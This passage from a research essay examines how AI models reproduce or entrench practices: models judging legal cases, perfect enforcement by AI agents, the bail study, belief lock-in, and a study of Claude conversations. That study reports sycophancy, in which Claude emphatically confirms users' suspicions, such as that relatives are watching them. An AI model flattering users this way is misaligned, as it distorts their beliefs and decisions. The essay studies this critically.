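That inference is weaker than it looks, because judges may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a lie and still be too easily swayed by a likeable defendant. With 31 judges and four versions, only about eight judges read each one, and they knew their answers wouldn't send anyone to prison or set anyone free. The experiment shows that the model and the judges responded to different things, but not whose decisions were more just. Posner and Saran write that the answer may depend less on progress in AI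 than on old disputes about what judging is.

### A car accident and a newer model

Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, concerns a passenger injured in a car accident while a friend was driving, and the court must choose which jurisdiction's law applies. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic each side was, and whether the law was a rule or a standard. A rule fixes the answer in advance, for example by applying the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard leaves more to judgement, such as which place has the closest connection to the case.

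GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had decided the same case did not always do so. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, as the original study of the judges had done. They caution that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it allows. But the judges also occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. A perfect score is therefore partly an improvement, but the scoring doesn't distinguish a judge's mistakes from departures she made out of a sense of fairness.

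*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a much larger test, which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the legal rules when told to decide by what was just, while people weighed the two against each other.

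This weakens the suggestion in the summary of *Judge AI* that formalism is built into the models. The models could respond to considerations of justice, but they followed whichever instruction they were given. Katz and Zamir also softened the models' formalism a little by mentioning sympathy or asking for a prediction of what judges would do, although the models stayed far more rigid than people. If an agency used such a model, whoever wrote its instructions would decide, for every case at once, a question that officials now decide case by case.

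The models also varied much less from one decision to the next than people did, but that consistency may not extend to questions where the law is unclear. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) draws on data from the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, in which three models' answers differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, about as much as a typical person's answer did (21 to 23 points). All the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may balance law and fairness differently.

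### Exceptions as evidence that a rule is failing

Posner and Saran defend discretion mainly because it can prevent a bad result in the case at hand. Discretion may also help people discover that a rule needs changing.

Suppose a benefits office withholds a month's payment whenever a claimant returns a form late. In one year 1,000 forms arrive late, 200 of them from people who were in hospital. Officials excuse 150 of these people and write down why. Anyone who reviews the files will find 150 exceptions with the same cause and can propose an exemption for hospital stays.

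A system that applies the rule exactly stops all 1,000 payments, and an audit finds that every decision was correct. If one in 20 of the 200 hospital patients appeals, the office hears about ten hospital cases instead of 150. The other 190 patients lose a month's money, and nobody reading the files would see a reason to look into it.

In 1769, the jurist William Blackstone described how English juries valued stolen goods at less than twelve pence, even when they were worth far more, because theft above that value could carry the death penalty. The threshold was centuries old, and prices had risen greatly since it was set. The juries' false valuations saved lives and also showed that the law no longer matched what people thought thieves deserved.

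Parliament abolished that threshold only in 1827, and the juries' leniency may be one reason it took so long. An exception reduces the pressure to change a rule, especially when the person who grants it doesn't record it. If the benefits officials quietly backdated the patients' forms, the patients would get their money, but the office would not find out that the rule was causing a problem.

Applying a rule strictly can provoke reform faster. US President Ulysses S. Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that he knew no method of getting bad laws repealed as effective as enforcing them strictly. Ofqual's formula lasted only four days, though people who lose a payment one at a time mostly can't compare their cases as the pupils it graded did.

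Officials can also follow a rule and still report that it is bad. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, explained how she does this in an August 2025 conversation with Rapoport in the *ABI Journal*. If the law compels a bad result, she says, she will hold her nose and follow it, but she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the outcome or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. The litigant gets no relief, but the objection reaches people who can change the rule.

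A court could tell a language model to write such footnotes, and an agency could have its benefits system count late forms from hospital patients, but somebody would first have to anticipate that the information might matter. A clerk who meets a case the rule-makers never imagined can notice it without being told to look.

Applying rules exactly removes useful evidence when officials used to make exceptions for good reasons, those exceptions left a visible trace, and nothing else now reveals the same problem. In the Dutch childcare scandal, such exceptions were often missing, because judges had room to be lenient but for years did not use it.

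### When every offence is caught

Exact application reaches more cases if a government can also detect every breach. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) examines what might happen if AI agents that outperform people wrote, interpreted and enforced laws. Authorities now lack the staff to find most minor offences. Agents working at superhuman speed and scale could make "perfect enforcement" possible, with a penalty for even the smallest breach.

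Enforcing a law every time it is broken would change its effect, even if its wording stayed the same. Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit 100 times a year, the police catch her 1% of the time, and the fine is £300. She pays about £300 a year. If cameras and AI agents caught her every time, she would pay £30,000, and the fine would have to fall to £3 to keep her annual total the same. Legislators would have to reconsider every penalty they had set on the assumption that most offenders escape.

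Kolt worries mainly that perfect enforcement would end people's ability to resist unjust laws, for example through civil disobedience. It could also block reform through the courts, because the authorities might punish a law's challengers before any judge had heard them.

The students who practiced civil disobedience at segregated lunch counters in the American South in 1960 expected the police to arrest them, and the arrests won them public attention. Making punishment certain would not have defeated that tactic. Software that stops the act beforehand would defeat it, as would a penalty that nobody else sees, such as an automatic deduction from a bank account.

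Kolt also warns that enforcement by AI agents would give great power to whoever controls them. A company could tell its agents to overlook laws that hurt its business, and an authoritarian government could use its own to suppress dissent. Human police have to be persuaded or coerced into such work, and Kulveit and colleagues fear losing that check.

Applying rules exactly also has benefits. Kolt notes that AI could make the law more consistent, which many philosophers regard as part of the rule of law. Selective enforcement lets officials pick on people they dislike, and a driver whom the police stop every week might welcome a camera that treats her like everyone else. *Superintelligence and Law* explores possibilities and offers no evidence of how likely they are.

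### Hartzog and Silbey's case against AI in institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, claim that AI will wear down courts, universities and the press even if nobody misuses it and it works according to its design. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An institution is a set of shared norms and values that guides a field such as law or medicine. Organisations such as courts and hospitals put it into practice.
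2. Institutions need a purpose, expertise, independence, and people in defined roles who answer for their decisions. People inside and outside must also accept them as legitimate.
3. They sustain all this through everyday contact between people. Disagreement is part of it, and lets an institution adapt.
4. AI tempts people to hand over skilled work, so they lose expertise. It automates choices, which removes moments of reflection and conflict, and it replaces contact with other people.
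5. Pressure to save time and money makes people give in to these temptations, so safeguards tend to erode.
6. Institutions that use AI therefore become rigid, lose legitimacy and eventually fail.

The paper's example of healthy adaptation is the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to defeat polio. Once vaccination had largely succeeded, the charity turned to birth defects and premature birth. An AI system that had learned how to run a good polio campaign from the charity's records could not have decided that the charity needed a new purpose.

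Researchers could test the claim about lost expertise by measuring how well court clerks research a question unaided, giving half of them an AI tool for a year, and then testing everyone again without it. The result might well differ between experienced clerks and new ones who never learned to do the research alone.

There is some evidence that people go along with automated choices. Biased advice swayed people in the hiring experiment by Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues, and doctors changed very little when they reviewed care-management referrals. But in its welfare project, Amsterdam kept arguing and changed course while using AI, which is hard to reconcile with Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI extinguishes these features "at every turn".

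The article's argument about the rule of law relies more on definition. In an April 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Horwitz summarises it as a warning that AI in legal decisions will destroy accountability to human judgement expressed through reasons. If the rule of law requires human judgement by definition, then no software could satisfy it, however fair its decisions and however easy they were to appeal. The argument would therefore need evidence to alarm anyone who rejects that definition.

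Posner makes a testable version of this claim. In his lecture, he argued that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. If so, a losing party might rebut those reasons without changing the decision. But he also thinks that judges' published reasons often differ from their real ones, so the fair test is whether a model's explanations are less reliable than a judge's.

The strongest claim is that AI will substantially damage institutions even when people deploy it as well as possible. A court that used AI for years and kept its expertise and public trust would be evidence against this. Defenders could reply that the court had deteriorated in ways nobody had measured, but then no observation could refute the claim.

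Whether safeguards last depends on how people behave. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure that staff can check the system's work, and use AI only where it doesn't damage an agency's legitimacy. They reply that people under pressure to work fast or make money will weaken such rules. That forecast is reasonable, but it depends on each agency's incentives, some of which legislators can change.

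### Real institutions and their flaws

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey that he drafted with Claude's help. Jotwell reports that he asks what they are comparing AI to when they say it destroys institutions. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, yet they mostly describe how institutions ought to work. Many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer, so their alternative to flawed advice from an AI system is often no advice at all.

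Horwitz reads the dispute partly as one about caution. Perlman wants to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use of AI, whereas Hartzog and Silbey think the possible damage is so severe and irreversible that society should take precautions first. Horwitz also suggests that AI is speeding up a decline in respect for institutional roles that began well before these tools arrived. His example is the *New York Times* in 2020, where reporters protested against the editor of the separate opinion section and the publisher gave way to them.

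In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell and three colleagues give another reason to question the contrast between human institutions and machines. They compare AI models with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense huge amounts of information into forms people can use. Bureaucracies have always had to simplify. The benefits office reduced each claimant to a few boxes on a form long before anyone proposed automating it, and people left out the box for "in hospital".

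If Farrell and his colleagues are right, simplification alone can't explain why AI is dangerous to institutions. It matters more whether the people who use the simplified record still meet the claimant, and whether they can add a box to the form for something it leaves out.

### Inconsistent judges and the bail study

Discretion also lets irrelevant things affect a decision. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a finding that parole boards rule favourably less often as a session goes on, then more often again after a meal break. Critics have suggested that the order of the cases explains much of this pattern. The paper also cites the economists Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that Louisiana judges gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. That effect can't be defended as mercy or as a signal for reform.

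*Man and machine* (2026) describes a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, the best-known attempt to measure the harm from such inconsistency. American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. The researchers trained a model to predict what defendants would do if released, rather than to copy the judges. In simulation, following its predictions could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime.

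The judges struggled most with high-risk defendants. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest ones.

Suppose 1,000 defendants include 200 high-risk people, half of whom would commit a crime if released, and 800 low-risk people, a tenth of whom would.

| Who decides | High-risk people jailed | Low-risk people jailed | Crimes by those released |
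|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 100 | 200 | 110 |
| Model, jailing as many people | 200 | 100 | 70 |
| Model, allowing as much crime | 140 | 0 | 110 |

The model could prevent 40 crimes, or keep 160 people out of jail, just by choosing more carefully.

Kleinberg and his co-authors trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. Most surprisingly, it too reduced crime more than the judges did. In the example, the judges jail half the high-risk defendants and a quarter of the low-risk ones. A model that copies them learns these general tendencies but not their inconsistency. If the court then jails the 300 people who most resemble those the judges jailed, it will jail all 200 high-risk defendants and only 100 low-risk ones, as the outcome model did.

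This helps only if the tendency is sound, because a consistent copy can amplify a bad habit that the judges followed only some of the time. Suppose prejudice leads the judges to jail 250 low-risk defendants and only 50 high-risk ones, and the defendants they release commit 130 crimes. The copy will learn to prefer jailing low-risk defendants and will jail 300 of them, and crimes will rise to 150.

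The bail study is limited because the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, and because they relied on crime records that police patrols can skew. *Man and machine* reports that recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool used in American courts, produced more errors and more false alarms about reoffending than judges working alone. Judges who followed the tool would have imposed cash bail more harshly than necessary, so an algorithm is not always better than an inconsistent judge.

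### The five questions

The language models matched written law more closely than judges' behavior. They had learned what Posner calls the "official story" of judging, so they reproduced judges' justifications rather than their actual decision-making. The copying model in the bail study came closer to judges' actual practice, but with much of the inconsistency removed.

Whether the models were worse than judges depends on why the judges departed from the law. GPT-5 had a clear advantage in avoiding real mistakes that judges made, but it would also have failed to make any justified exceptions. Researchers have not yet run an experiment that separates judges' justified departures from their mistakes. They could start by asking a separate panel to assess each departure without knowing who made it.

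No study has tested whether exact application makes a bad rule last longer. A test would need a long comparison, as in policing, that recorded how quickly each agency noticed and changed a failing rule. English juries and Dutch judges show that a harsh law can last a long time even when people apply it. AI could spread a practice more widely. Kolt expects most legal agents to run on a handful of underlying models, which would carry the same legal values and errors into every agency that used them.

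People have better ways to contest a court's decision than a hospital's or an employer's, because judges usually give reasons and the loser can often appeal. A claimant whose payment stopped because she sent in a form late notices at once, unlike Ruth or Priya. But an appeal is about whether the office applied the rule correctly, and in her case it did. She needs someone with the power to make an exception or change the rule.

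No court in these studies had handed its decisions to a model, so none had to return them to people. Software could make amending a rule quick, because every office would apply the new version the next day. Going back to human decisions might be much slower. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers when it dropped Smart Check, but an agency that had let its experienced staff go would first have to train replacements.

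## Language models that return people's beliefs to them

In the court studies, the judges did not learn from the language models trained on their opinions, but chatbots can influence the people they learn from. A user might pick up a belief from a chatbot and repeat it online, and the developer might then use that post to train the next version. This loop resembles the one in predictive policing, but with beliefs in place of crime records.

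In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that language models that return people's beliefs to them will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. They call the result *lock-in*, a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs dominates and persists while the alternatives fade or vanish. Kulveit and colleagues fear a culture that no longer needs people to carry it, whereas under lock-in people would still carry their culture but stop changing it.

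### How a belief could lock in

In the mathematical model behind this prediction, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. The people never talk to one another, but each keeps making observations, which are noisy but right on average. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result to them, and they adjust their beliefs in response.

Suppose 100 commuters want to know how long a new bus route takes. The true average is 30 minutes, but Nadia's first few trips are slow, and she tells her chatbot that the bus takes 36. The chatbot combines her estimate with the other 99 and tells everyone that the bus takes 32 minutes. Nadia takes this as independent confirmation that the bus is slow, although her own estimate helped produce it. She reports back with more confidence, and the chatbot counts the same few trips again.

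Whether this double counting does lasting damage depends on how much the users and the chatbot trust each other. Beliefs lock in when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

- **N − 1** is the number of users (N includes the AI).
- **λ₁** is the weight the AI gives to each user's stated belief.
- **λ₂** is the weight each user gives to the AI's answer. A weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own belief.

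If both weights are 0.09, a belief that passes from the 100 users to the chatbot and back returns with 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 of its earlier weight. After ten round trips only about an eighth of the original weight is left, and new journeys gradually bring everyone's estimate to 30 minutes. If both weights are 0.11, each round trip multiplies the belief's weight by 1.21, so after ten it is nearly seven times the original. New journeys add evidence at a steady rate, which is too slow to outweigh the growing weight of early beliefs, so the group becomes ever more certain of an answer based mostly on its first few journeys.

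Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since with 100 users each weight only has to exceed 0.1. But they point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the chatbot treats all 100 commuters together as no more reliable than one of them, each gets a weight of 0.01, and their beliefs would lock in only if they trusted the chatbot more than themselves.

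The proof also counts a belief as false if it is not exactly right. A group that locks in at 31 minutes has a false but harmless belief. When 100 people make independent errors, most of the errors cancel out. The danger is greater when early errors are in the same direction, for example because roadworks delayed everyone in the first week. Fact-checking and anything an AI learns from sources other than its users work against lock-in, but nobody yet knows how strong these effects are compared with the loop.

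### Simulated opinions and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. Copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on topics from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Another copy played an expert they consulted, though it took its beliefs from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court. Opinions on it started at an average of about 0.5 and ended around 0.9.

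The simulated people were all the same model and could not look anything up, so their agreement is weak evidence about humans.

For evidence from real users, the researchers turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year, through a website that gave access to both. The messages rarely show what someone believes, so the researchers measured the variety of concepts in them. They arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch, then took pairs at random and found the smallest branch containing both. If S is the number of concepts in the whole tree and s the number on that branch, diversity is:

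D = 1 − log(average of S/s) / log S

In a tree of a million concepts, S/s and diversity are both 1 if pairs meet only at the trunk. If every pair shares a branch of 1,000 concepts, S/s is 1,000 and diversity is 0.5. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

If chatbots narrow people's thinking, diversity should fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

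The hypothesis also predicts that the trend will turn downward when the website switches to a version trained on newer human data. On the main measure, this happened at all three switches the researchers could test. One of these results is doubtful, because three of the other five measures showed no significant drop at that switch and a fourth moved in the opposite direction.

New versions might have attracted different people, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users. Among them, updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

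The drops in diversity could have other causes. People may have started using the two models for different kinds of work, although Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. A new version might also change what people write for reasons unrelated to what it learned from users, such as refusing more requests. And someone who raises fewer subjects may not have changed their mind about any of them. The researchers say they are not yet certain why diversity dropped and want AI companies to run randomised experiments.

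### A small bias passed from people to AI and back

Laboratory experiments can separate reproduction from amplification because the experimenters know the right answers. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

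Another 50 people then did the task with the classifier. They gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before working with it, they had answered "more sad" about half the time. By the last round they had learned its bias, and 61% of their initial answers were "more sad", even though they gave these before seeing the classifier's answer for that group of faces.

The bias did not grow when people took the classifier's place. Participants who had studied the first group's answers chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group, and their answers did not measurably change the next group's.

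Part of the AI's influence came from participants knowing it was an AI. They changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when a person did. When the experimenters told them the AI was a human, they still picked up its bias, but less of it.

Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on different sets of answers to find out why it exaggerated the bias. The table shows how far each set, and the classifier trained on it, leaned towards "more sad", in percentage points above 50%.

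| Answers used for training | Bias in the answers | Bias in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' own (63% correct) | 3 | 15 |
| Random, but slightly more often "more sad" | 3 | 50 |

When the answers are random, the faces don't help predict them, so the classifier's best strategy is to give the more common answer every time. If 53% of the answers are "more sad", always choosing "more sad" is right 53% of the time. The less consistent people are, the more a classifier relies on whichever answer they give more often. The copying model in the bail example amplified prejudice in a similar way, by always following a tendency that the judges had followed only some of the time.

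Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had a smaller effect. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of its pictures showed white men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from sets of six faces. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no rise.

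The experimenters did not train another AI on the final group's answers, so it is unclear whether a second round would have increased the bias again. They also did not test how long the bias lasted. And people have less reason to resist a suggestion about faces they glimpsed for half a second than one about their politics.

### What happens in ordinary conversations

*Who's in Charge?* examines beliefs and decisions that matter more to people, using about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write "Gradual Disempowerment".

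They define people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill does not count in itself, so a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

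A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Severe cases of users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were each rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

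Evidence of actual harm was rarer still. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

When Claude risked distorting a user's view of reality, it mostly did so by agreeing with them, and rarely by making things up. Users described a suspicion, such as that relatives or colleagues were watching them, and Claude emphatically confirmed it. The users then built on that confirmation, and most of these conversations escalated.

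Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree *sycophancy*, and models other than Claude show it too. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and co-authors reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic answers were common across leading models. Such answers could make people trust the AI more and be less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel.

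*Who's in Charge?* rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise continued for months. Users may also have grown more willing to confide in Claude. As Claude made fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users may have used the buttons to complain about them, which would leave a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

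Users rated these conversations higher even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that trained directly on such ratings would reward agreement and strengthen the loop.

Anthropic's training appears to be more neutral than that. The authors tested a *preference model*, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to lead a chatbot to disempower the user. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

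All these rates are rough. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. Small error rates also matter a lot for rare categories. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for distorting reality, and if the model wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 3,000, about 500 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A Claude model also judged other Claude models' answers, so it may have missed faults it shares with them.

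The data came from one company, and other companies' chatbots behave differently and attract different users. The authors also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not see what a user did afterwards.

### Convergence and division

Sycophancy would strengthen people's existing beliefs, whereas the lock-in model predicts that everyone will come to agree. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a working draft led from the University of Toronto, describes both possibilities. In *belief homogenisation*, many people rely on a few similarly trained models, and public debate draws on a narrower range of arguments and ways of defining a problem. In *belief reinforcement*, an assistant adapts to each user and makes that person's existing views harder to revise.

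Suppose a town is arguing about a bypass. On a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), half the residents are at 30 and half at 70. If they all absorb the same balanced answer from one chatbot, the two halves might move to 45 and 55. If each resident instead has an assistant that remembers and supports their opinion, the halves might move to 15 and 85. The average is 50 in both cases, so a survey that reported only averages would not show the change. If both effects occur and are equally strong, they cancel out, and even the gap between the two halves stays the same.

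The effects can also occur together without cancelling out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that shared models may standardise the language of arguments while personalisation makes people's beliefs diverge. Residents who used to talk about an orchard or a dangerous school crossing might all start writing about cost, traffic and the environment, while growing more hostile to the other side's conclusion. The diversity measure used on WildChat could detect the narrower range of subjects but not the wider gap in opinion.

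In the lock-in model, giving each commuter a private chatbot makes the threshold much harder to reach. With one user per chatbot, λ₁ × λ₂ has to exceed 1, so if the two weights are equal, each must be above 1 instead of 0.1. The user would then have to trust the chatbot more than themselves, and the chatbot would have to defer to the user just as strongly. Some conversations in *Who's in Charge?* look rather like this mutual deference.

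Homogenisation can do harm even when the shared view is usually right. An earlier draft of the Toronto paper, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026), explains this with Condorcet's jury theorem, a 1785 result about majority votes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 90% of the time. The group makes worse decisions even though each person is better informed. Similarly, two firms could hire worse people by sharing a better algorithm. Real voters are less independent than the theorem assumes, because they already follow the same news.

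Reinforcement would harm a whole society only if assistants displaced sources that expose people to disagreement, long-term memory were common, and companies gained more from keeping users than from correcting them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that recent fears about online "filter bubbles" were overstated, and that people's face-to-face contacts are more politically segregated than their online ones.

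They expect chatbots to have a stronger effect because a chatbot can respond to a particular person's doubts. They cite an experiment with 900 participants in which some people debated a version of GPT-4 that had personal details about them. These people had over 80% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another human. Because the comparison was with human opponents, the figure does not show how much the personal details contributed. A chatbot could also persuade someone to give up a false belief, so the experiment is evidence that chatbots can change beliefs, but not that they make them more or less accurate.

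The earlier draft acknowledges that it is hard to predict whether convergence or reinforcement will dominate, and that researchers still lack studies of how language models affect whole populations.

### Narrower topics in science

Scientists publish what they work on, which makes changes in their interests easier to measure than changes in private opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a study accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They used one language model to identify research that had used AI and another to place every paper in an abstract space where similar papers lie close together. They then measured how wide an area different batches of papers covered.

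AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Researchers may therefore have concentrated on popular problems without building much on each other's work.

Individual scientists had good reason to adopt AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not, though more successful scientists may also have been quicker to adopt it.

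Hao and colleagues tested several explanations for the narrowing and found that AI research gathered where data were plentiful, while a topic's original importance and its funding made little difference. The availability of data is therefore a more likely cause than a belief loop. Most of the period also predates large language models, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots.

The researchers' comparison does not establish their claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics science studies. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they could cluster together without science as a whole becoming narrower, unless they drew people away from other subjects. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully identify cause and effect.

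### Evidence that models can widen or correct views

The loop can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were drifting to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Another group worked only with the accurate algorithm, and their improvement was larger and grew over time.

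The experimenters could build a perfect algorithm because they controlled the dots, and nobody has one for politics. But Thomas Costello and co-authors found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4, which they had instructed to argue against conspiracy theories, weakened people's belief in them. A chatbot trained to please its users may not argue against their beliefs.

Some measures of variety also rose. GPT-3.5 users on WildChat raised a wider range of moral and political subjects over the year, possibly because they were learning how much a chatbot could do. In the study of science, an AI paper and the papers citing it together covered 3.46% more ground than a non-AI paper and those citing it.

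Companies that want AI to make scientific discoveries have a reason to build models that produce more varied ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect that incentive to be weak in government, law and finance, where customers often prefer predictable wording. They accept that an assistant that knew a user's values could explain an opponent's argument in terms the user would take seriously, but they doubt companies will build one while agreeing with users is better for business.

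### The five questions

Whether a system matched people's beliefs depended partly on how consistent those people were. The classifier in the faces experiment exactly reproduced a small bias when it learned from answers that were otherwise correct, but made the bias five times larger when it learned from people's own answers. Claude often repeated users' suspicions back to them more emphatically, but nobody has measured how much stronger the suspicions became.

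The classifier was worse than the people it replaced because it passed on more bias. No such comparison exists for chatbots. Friends and online forums also tell people that their partner is a narcissist, and the Claude study could not show what users would otherwise have heard.

No study here shows that a chatbot made a belief last longer across a population. The WildChat results are compatible with the lock-in hypothesis but have too many other explanations. It is more plausible that chatbots spread beliefs widely, because many people consult the same few models.

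This kind of influence is hard for people to notice. Participants in the dots experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Most Claude users who acted on a false belief gave no sign of doubting it afterwards. Conversations with a chatbot are also private, and usually only the company has enough of them to find a pattern.

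Companies can undo a sudden change in a chatbot's behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after widespread complaints that it had become too flattering. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, which they could not have done if the flattery had increased gradually over several years. Withdrawing the update did not correct anything users had come to believe in the meantime. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also argue that the incentives behind the flattery remain.

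## How to find out whether a system is entrenching a practice

None of the studies in these seven cases established that software entrenched a practice, and most examined a system only at one moment or over a few months.

A bias audit has the same limitation. Suppose an auditor finds that the hypothetical lender approves creditworthy northerners 10 percentage points more often than creditworthy southerners. That is good evidence of unfair treatment. But the gap could have been 20 points or 5 before the lender adopted its model, and the loan officers might have closed it by now if they had kept making the decisions themselves. A second audit three years later would show whether the gap was growing or shrinking, but not what the officers would have done.

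### Comparing lenders with and without the software

Researchers can estimate what the officers would have done by following similar lenders that never adopted a model. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Suppose both groups of lenders start with a gap of 10 points, and researchers measure it again after three years:

| | Gap at the start | Gap after three years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
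| Lenders that adopted the model | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Lenders that did not | 10 | 6 | −4 |

The model's estimated effect is the adopters' change minus the other lenders' change:

(9 − 10) − (6 − 10) = 3 points

An auditor who saw only the adopters would report a small improvement. The comparison suggests that the gap would have shrunk by 3 more points without the model, which would count as entrenchment even though the gap did shrink.

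That conclusion depends on *parallel trends*, the assumption that the adopters' gap would also have fallen by 4 points if they had kept their loan officers. Nobody can observe this directly, but earlier records can cast doubt on it. Suppose the adopters' gap fell from 11 points to 10 in the three years before adoption, while the other lenders' gap fell from 14 to 10. In that case, each group's gap kept falling at its earlier rate after adoption, and the model may have had no effect on the adopters' gap.

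Even if the earlier trends match, something else may change when a lender adopts the software. New managers might buy it to cut costs and also close the southern branches. Harm from the closures would then look like harm from the model. If a lender instead buys the software as part of a serious effort to treat people fairly, the other changes it makes could hide harm that the model causes.

The two groups can also affect each other. Southerners whom the adopters refuse may apply to the other lenders and change the mix of applicants there. Some of those lenders may copy the adopters' criteria without buying the model, in which case the comparison will understate the model's effect.

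When two groups start with gaps of different sizes, the comparison between them can depend on whether change is measured in points or as a proportion. If the gap falls from 20 points to 15 in one group and from 10 to 7.5 in the other, both gaps have shrunk by a quarter, but the first has shrunk by twice as many points. Researchers should therefore choose their measure before they see the results.

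They also need many lenders. Suppose each group contains 20 lenders, and the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across lenders. The 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 3 points would run from about 0 to 6, so the model might have had no effect. With 50 lenders in each group, the interval would run from about 1 to 5.

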